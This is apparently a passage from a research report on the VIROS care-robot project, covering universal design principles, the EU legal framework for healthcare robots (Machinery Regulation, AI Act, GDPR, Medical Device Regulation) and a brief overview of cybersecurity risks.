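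Every patient has to meet the robot for the first time, so it is useful that short meetings can show what frightens or confuses people at first, though they can't show whether the fear wears off. ExCITE's researchers concluded from usability tests that people needed time to get used to the robot. Months of use could also cause problems that a first meeting can't reveal, such as people becoming too attached to a robot or relying on it too much.

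The choice of participants limits the results further. The article on van Otterdijk's work refers to a nursing home, but *Age-Old Gesture* thanks an activity centre for seniors. People who can get to an activity centre are probably healthier than nursing-home residents, who are more likely to need a care robot. Handshakes are also a cultural habit, so the results may not apply in countries where people usually greet each other by bowing, though concerns about stuck wheels and error codes should apply more widely.

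### The case for universal design

Universal design means designing a product so that as many people as possible can use it, whatever their abilities. Saplacan, Zada Pajalic and Tørresen ask in the title of a 2023 handbook chapter whether robots in home and healthcare services should follow it. Khaksar and colleagues set out the main argument for applying it to robots, which is that people have a right to healthcare without discrimination. If a health service relies on a robot that some patients can't understand or operate, those patients get a worse service. Designers already apply universal design to buildings and websites, but have rarely applied it to robots.

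Saplacan's slides give examples for each of the seven principles:

| Principle | Example for a care robot |
|---|---|
| Equitable use | Children can use it, and older adults don't feel that it treats them like children |
| Flexibility in use | It rises for someone standing and lowers itself for someone sitting |
| Simple and intuitive use | Its red stop button is always visible and in the same place |
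| Perceptible information | It explains a fault in the user's own language, without error codes |
| Tolerance for error | It tries to find out why someone refuses breakfast and doesn't punish them |
| Low physical effort | People can use it without bending or stretching |
| Size and space for use | It doesn't fill the room, but is big enough that nobody trips over it |

The principles are harder to apply together. Saplacan suggests that a robotic arm should look like a human arm because that makes it intuitive, but she also warns that a robot's looks can lead people to overestimate it. One of her interviewees mentioned a Japanese proposal that robots should have no physical features they don't use. According to the slides, the stop button should always be visible, but a later slide puts it on the robot's back, where someone facing the robot couldn't see it and a wheelchair user might not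 be able to reach it.

Here too, adapting to users conflicts with protecting their privacy. The slides propose a robot that speaks differently to older patients, children and nurses. A robot with a few fixed settings would need less data, but it would suit fewer people.

A screen, speech and adjustable height all add to a robot's price, and half of the 20 projects in the review had economic aims such as making robots affordable. A hospital might do better to buy two simple robots for different patients than one designed to suit everybody. People with dementia or autism may also need a specialised design. Saplacan notes that Romibo has no mouth, so autistic children don't know where its voice is coming from.

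These objections are strongest against a single robot body for everyone, and much weaker against plain-language error messages, a choice between speech and text, and a stop button within reach. Such changes are fairly cheap, and the error messages would deal with a problem that older people had with robots in their homes.

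## What did the project conclude about law and security for robots?

EU law deals better with a care robot's physical safety than with its effects on people's minds, and it regulates the sale of a robot much more closely than its use. These legal conclusions come mainly from Bygrave, Mahler, Lintvedt and their colleagues. Tørresen co-supervised Lintvedt's doctorate and co-wrote the paper with Mahler on data trade-offs, but he wrote none of the legal articles behind these conclusions. The project produced much less on security than on privacy.

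### Mental health and medical devices

The project's earliest legal finding concerned the Medical Device Regulation, the EU's safety and performance law for products with a medical purpose. According to Cristin, the researchers found weaknesses in how the regulation protects people from the risks of healthcare robots, "particularly mental health threats", and recommended revising it. The entry contains no example of such a threat and no reference to a paper behind the finding. It dates from February 2021, three months before the regulation began to apply, so the researchers could assess only its wording.

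Martin Ebers, a law scholar at the University of Tartu who was not working for VIROS, later reached a similar conclusion. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The regulation covers a product only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease, injury or disability. The label, instructions and advertising show what the manufacturer intends.
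2. A manufacturer can therefore sell a robot for everyday conversation with older people, and the regulation won't apply even if the robot could also serve a medical purpose.
3. Where the regulation does apply, the current requirements deal mainly with physical safety. There are no established standards for how an AI device should communicate with patients, or for the harm this could do to their mental health.
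4. National rules on medical practice protect patients' autonomy, dignity and trust, but they apply to health professionals. When a robot deals with a patient directly, the quality of the care depends on its program and not on the skill of the person operating it.

Manufacturers can't choose any label they like. They have to state known risks and say which patients the product is for, and Germany's Federal Supreme Court has ruled that limits on a product's purpose must not be arbitrary. The EU's Court of Justice has put more weight on the manufacturer's stated intention. When Ebers wrote, it had not yet ruled on a case in which a manufacturer was likely trying to avoid the regulation.

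The claim about physical safety can be challenged. The regulation aims at a high level of health protection and requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, which could easily include risks to mental health. But without a standard, manufacturers and inspectors have no agreed way to measure those risks. New standards could provide one without changing the regulation. The project's call for a revision makes more sense for robots the regulation doesn't cover, because new standards wouldn't help with those.

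### One robot, four laws

Suppose a hospital buys a robot that drives itself along the corridors and hands drinks to patients. It learns when each patient usually gets up, and alerts a nurse if someone isn't up by then. At least four EU laws could apply to it.

| Law | Who has to comply | What brings the robot under it |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Mainly the manufacturer | It has powered moving parts |
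| AI Act | The provider of the AI system and the organisation using it | It runs AI software, with duties that depend on the risk |
| GDPR | The hospital | It handles data about identifiable people |
| Medical Device Regulation | Mainly the manufacturer | The manufacturer intends a medical purpose |

In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, an article that VIROS partly funded, Mahler (2024) examines the Machinery Regulation, a 2023 safety law. The regulation does not use "robot" as a legal category, but robots normally meet its definition of machinery. It exempts certain household appliances, so its coverage of a robot sold for home use might be less clear.

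The manufacturer has to assess the risks over the robot's whole life, including any behaviour it is meant to learn. The robot must either stay within a set zone or be able to detect obstacles. A zone might be enough for a robot that carries samples to the laboratory, but a robot that hands out drinks on a ward has to detect people. A human supervisor must be able to stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe state.

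A robot that learns must not go beyond the tasks and space its manufacturer has defined. Mahler sees a practical difficulty, because the buyer usually decides what a robot does and where, and may later fit it with a new arm. He leaves this problem to future technical standards.

Mahler also says that manufacturers must consider psychological stress, for example because a tall robot may intimidate patients or children. This would partly fill the gap in medical-device law. But the passage he cites covers stress "faced by the operator", and a patient in bed isn't obviously the operator of a robot that drives up to them. *Navigating the Machinery Regulation*, a summary from the Robotics & AI Law Society (RAILS), also describes the duty as one towards the operator.

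Another passage, more useful to patients, requires that, where relevant, robots that learn and act with some autonomy "respond to people adequately and appropriately" through words, gestures or movement, and explain their planned actions to operators. Tørresen's group has shown how difficult responding to people could be, since most of the older people in its handshake study did not respond intuitively to the robot's gesture.

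### When the AI Act applies in full

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Mahler wrote about this approach in a 2022 chapter on the proposed act, *Between Risk Management and Proportionality*, which the University of Oslo lists among the project's publications. Risk management means finding and reducing hazards, while proportionality means that rules should not impose a greater burden than their purpose justifies.

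Whether the hospital's robot contains high-risk AI depends partly on which of its software keeps people safe. Mahler gives the example of an emergency stop that uses machine learning. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to check "self-evolving" software that performs a safety function, and this requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. Software that only learns what time patients get up would not become high-risk in this way.

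The pose-prediction network from Tørresen's group is harder to classify. It would perform a safety function if a robot relied on it to avoid hitting people. But developers may train such a network once and then leave it unchanged, and it is unclear whether it would then count as "self-evolving".

The robot could also come under the high-risk rules as a medical device. If the manufacturer advertises the morning alert as a way to monitor illness, the Medical Device Regulation probably applies. AI devices in all but the lowest of that regulation's four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) are high-risk under the AI Act. If the manufacturer sells the same alert as a convenience for staff, the robot may avoid both sets of requirements. Ebers calls the resulting distinction between high-risk and low-risk systems arbitrary, and the example suggests he is right.

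*Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023) analysed how the AI Act, then still a proposal, would work together with the Medical Device Regulation for medical AI. In the final versions, some terms and duties still don't match. The same AI system can be "high-risk" under the AI Act and medium-risk under the Medical Device Regulation. The Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, while the AI Act refers to "an appropriate balance".

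The laws also differ on systems that keep learning after they are sold. The Machinery Regulation allows this within limits, but according to Ebers, the independent bodies that certify medical devices don't currently approve such systems. Developers must freeze the software before certification, and a significant change requires a new assessment. This would seriously restrict a robot that adapts to its patients every day, though Ebers thinks it is appropriate where a mistake could kill or disable someone.

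### Three rules for one set of records

If the robot bumps into a patient, investigators will want to know what its software was doing. Mahler compares the rules on keeping records of this. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions, and sets a storage period of one year. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires.

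A company that deleted all its records after seven months could meet the AI Act's minimum and still break the Machinery Regulation. It could satisfy both by keeping the relevant records for a year. Deciding which records are relevant is harder, especially if they include pictures of patients. The injured patient may also have trouble getting the records, because the Machinery Regulation requires them only so that authorities can check compliance.

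The hospital also has to comply with the GDPR while using a robot that someone else designed. The University of Oslo raises this problem in its description of Lintvedt's doctorate. The hospital can ask for a robot that collects less data before it buys one, but a robot it already owns is hard to redesign.

### Too much law or too little?

Mahler mainly criticizes the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act for concentrating on putting products on the market. For example, both require that people can oversee a robot, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't specify when or how someone must do so. A hospital could buy robots that meet every requirement and then have one nurse supervise six of them at night. Lintvedt seems to share this concern. The university credits her and a journalist with a 2023 article in *Juristen*, a Norwegian lawyers' magazine. According to its headline, legislation does little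 to regulate the use of robots.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked for legislation on robotics as a whole, and some scholars still want a single law. Mahler would rather see how the new laws work before anyone adds to them, and he thinks many questions about how robots are used depend too much on the setting for a general rule. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is difficult to control. But the dilemma is also an argument against waiting, because hospitals that have built their routines around robots will find new limits harder to accept.

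Lintvedt wants a broader framework. In the abstract of *Under the Robot's Gaze* (2024), which Private Law Theory reproduces, she argues that EU rules focus too narrowly on particular functions. A social robot watches people with many sensors, and its presence can give it a "disciplinary power" over them, meaning that they may change how they behave because they feel watched. On this view, a robot could meet the separate rules on motors, software and data and still have a bad effect on a home. Mahler's safety rules barely cover this problem, but it is much harder to turn into a requirement that an inspector could check.

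Product law leaves some questions about use open, including consent. Lintvedt spoke about consent in human–robot interaction in 2022 and about when the law allows robots to interfere with people's autonomy in 2023. The university lists both as talks, without a published text. At the project's last symposium, Live Sunniva Hjort of the University of Oslo discussed patients' right to information about medical AI, according to the University of Oslo's *VIROS symposium 22 September 2023* (2023).

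In the hospital example, consent under the GDPR has to be free and informed, but a patient who depends on the staff may not feel able to refuse. Visitors who walk past the robot haven't consented either. The hospital would therefore probably need another legal basis for processing much of the data. A patient who accepts the sensors also hasn't necessarily agreed to let the robot touch them.

Bygrave gave a talk in 2024 called *EU Regulation of Smart Robotics: Too Much, Too Soon?* The university lists no text for it either, so the title shouldn't be treated as his conclusion. The hospital robot suggests that both complaints have some merit. Its manufacturer may face two sets of rules on human oversight and two on record-keeping, while no specific rule protects a patient who is frightened by the robot.

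### How a cyberattack becomes a physical danger

A robot can hurt someone because a part wears out or because an intruder has changed its commands. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2020), in *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, a study from outside VIROS, call the first a safety failure and the second a security failure. The patient's injury may be the same, but the two need different precautions, because testing for worn parts won't reveal a stolen password.

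An intruder can cause harm without taking control of the robot's arm. If the intruder falsifies sensor readings so that a corridor appears empty, the robot's own software may drive it into someone. An attacker could also lock the hospital out of the robot and demand money. Stopping is usually the safe response for a factory robot, but a patient may be waiting for a care robot to bring medicine or call for help. RAILS's *The Cost of a Hacker's Attack* therefore treats grounding a medical robot as a possible threat to life.

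In *Exploring care robots' cybersecurity threats from care robotics specialists' point of view*, specialists named remote access, spying and eavesdropping as the main threats, and the network connection as the main way in. This supports the Oslo group's choice to run pose prediction on the robot itself, although a robot that sends alerts still needs some connection. The study also calls for more research into why anyone would attack a care robot. Without it, estimates of how likely such attacks are will be mostly guesswork.

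Several writers want safety law to take account of this. In *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction*, Martinetti and colleagues (2021) urge policymakers to look beyond physical safety. The RAILS article recommends combining laws so that hospitals must protect their systems and manufacturers must make secure devices.

Bygrave discussed security in several talks. One from 2022, subtitled "A Case of the Hare and the Tortoise?", compared cybersecurity with cyber resilience as aims for regulation. Cybersecurity usually means protecting a system from attack, while resilience also includes coping with a successful attack and recovering from it. For a care robot, resilience might mean an arm that releases its grip safely when the software fails, and staff who can take over the robot's work. The university lists the talk without a text, so it is not clear which aim Bygrave preferred.

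The project did little technical work on security. The University of Oslo lists 18 scholarly publications from 2022 to 2024. Four have privacy or data protection in the title, and only one has security. That 2023 paper, which Tørresen wrote with Farzan Majeed Noori and others, applies machine learning to the security of electric vehicles, not care robots. A master's thesis that Tørresen co-supervised the same year was also about privacy. In it, Burhan Mohammad Sarfraz used face recognition on a service robot to find and obscure faces.

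None of the 18 titles refers to an attack on a care robot or a defence against one, though a paper with privacy in its title may also discuss security. That is a large gap for a project that set out to study security alongside privacy and safety. Another Norwegian project gave the subject more attention. Østfold University College's *SecuRoPS* describes a plan to develop threat models, design principles and guidelines for social robots in public places.

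### The law at the end of 2026

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to *When AI Moves*, an article by the security company VicOne. The regulation makes cybersecurity part of a machine's safety assessment, which should force manufacturers to consider the kinds of attack described above.

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of digital products. Its reporting duties began in September 2026 and the rest follow in December 2027, with fines of up to 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory and compliance*. The act exempts products under the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own security requirements. The manufacturer's stated purpose therefore also affects which security rules apply.

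In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so the dates in the 2024 text are no longer reliable.

The Commission also proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation in December 2025, but its stated aim was to simplify the rules, which VIROS had not asked for. EFPA, the European federation of psychologists' associations, also wants simpler rules. It told the Commission that the regulation is a poor fit for digital mental-health apps, which it considers less risky than other devices in the same class. It suggests some exemptions and assessment methods designed for psychological tools. Better methods could help with the risks that worried the Oslo team, but exemptions could leave more products unchecked.

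The Machinery Regulation's duty to reduce psychological stress comes closest to what the project recommended, though it is in a different law and may protect only operators. The EU has otherwise kept separate laws for machines, AI, data and medical devices, which is closer to Mahler's approach than to Lintvedt's.

Norway is not an EU member, but EU product laws take effect there through the European Economic Area agreement. Bygrave, Mahler and Lintvedt gave a talk in 2022 on how much freedom the AI Act would leave Norway. Norway may have considerable freedom over the use of care robots, because the EU has only limited powers over health services. It could decide for itself how many robots a nurse may supervise, or what a hospital has to tell patients before a robot enters their room.
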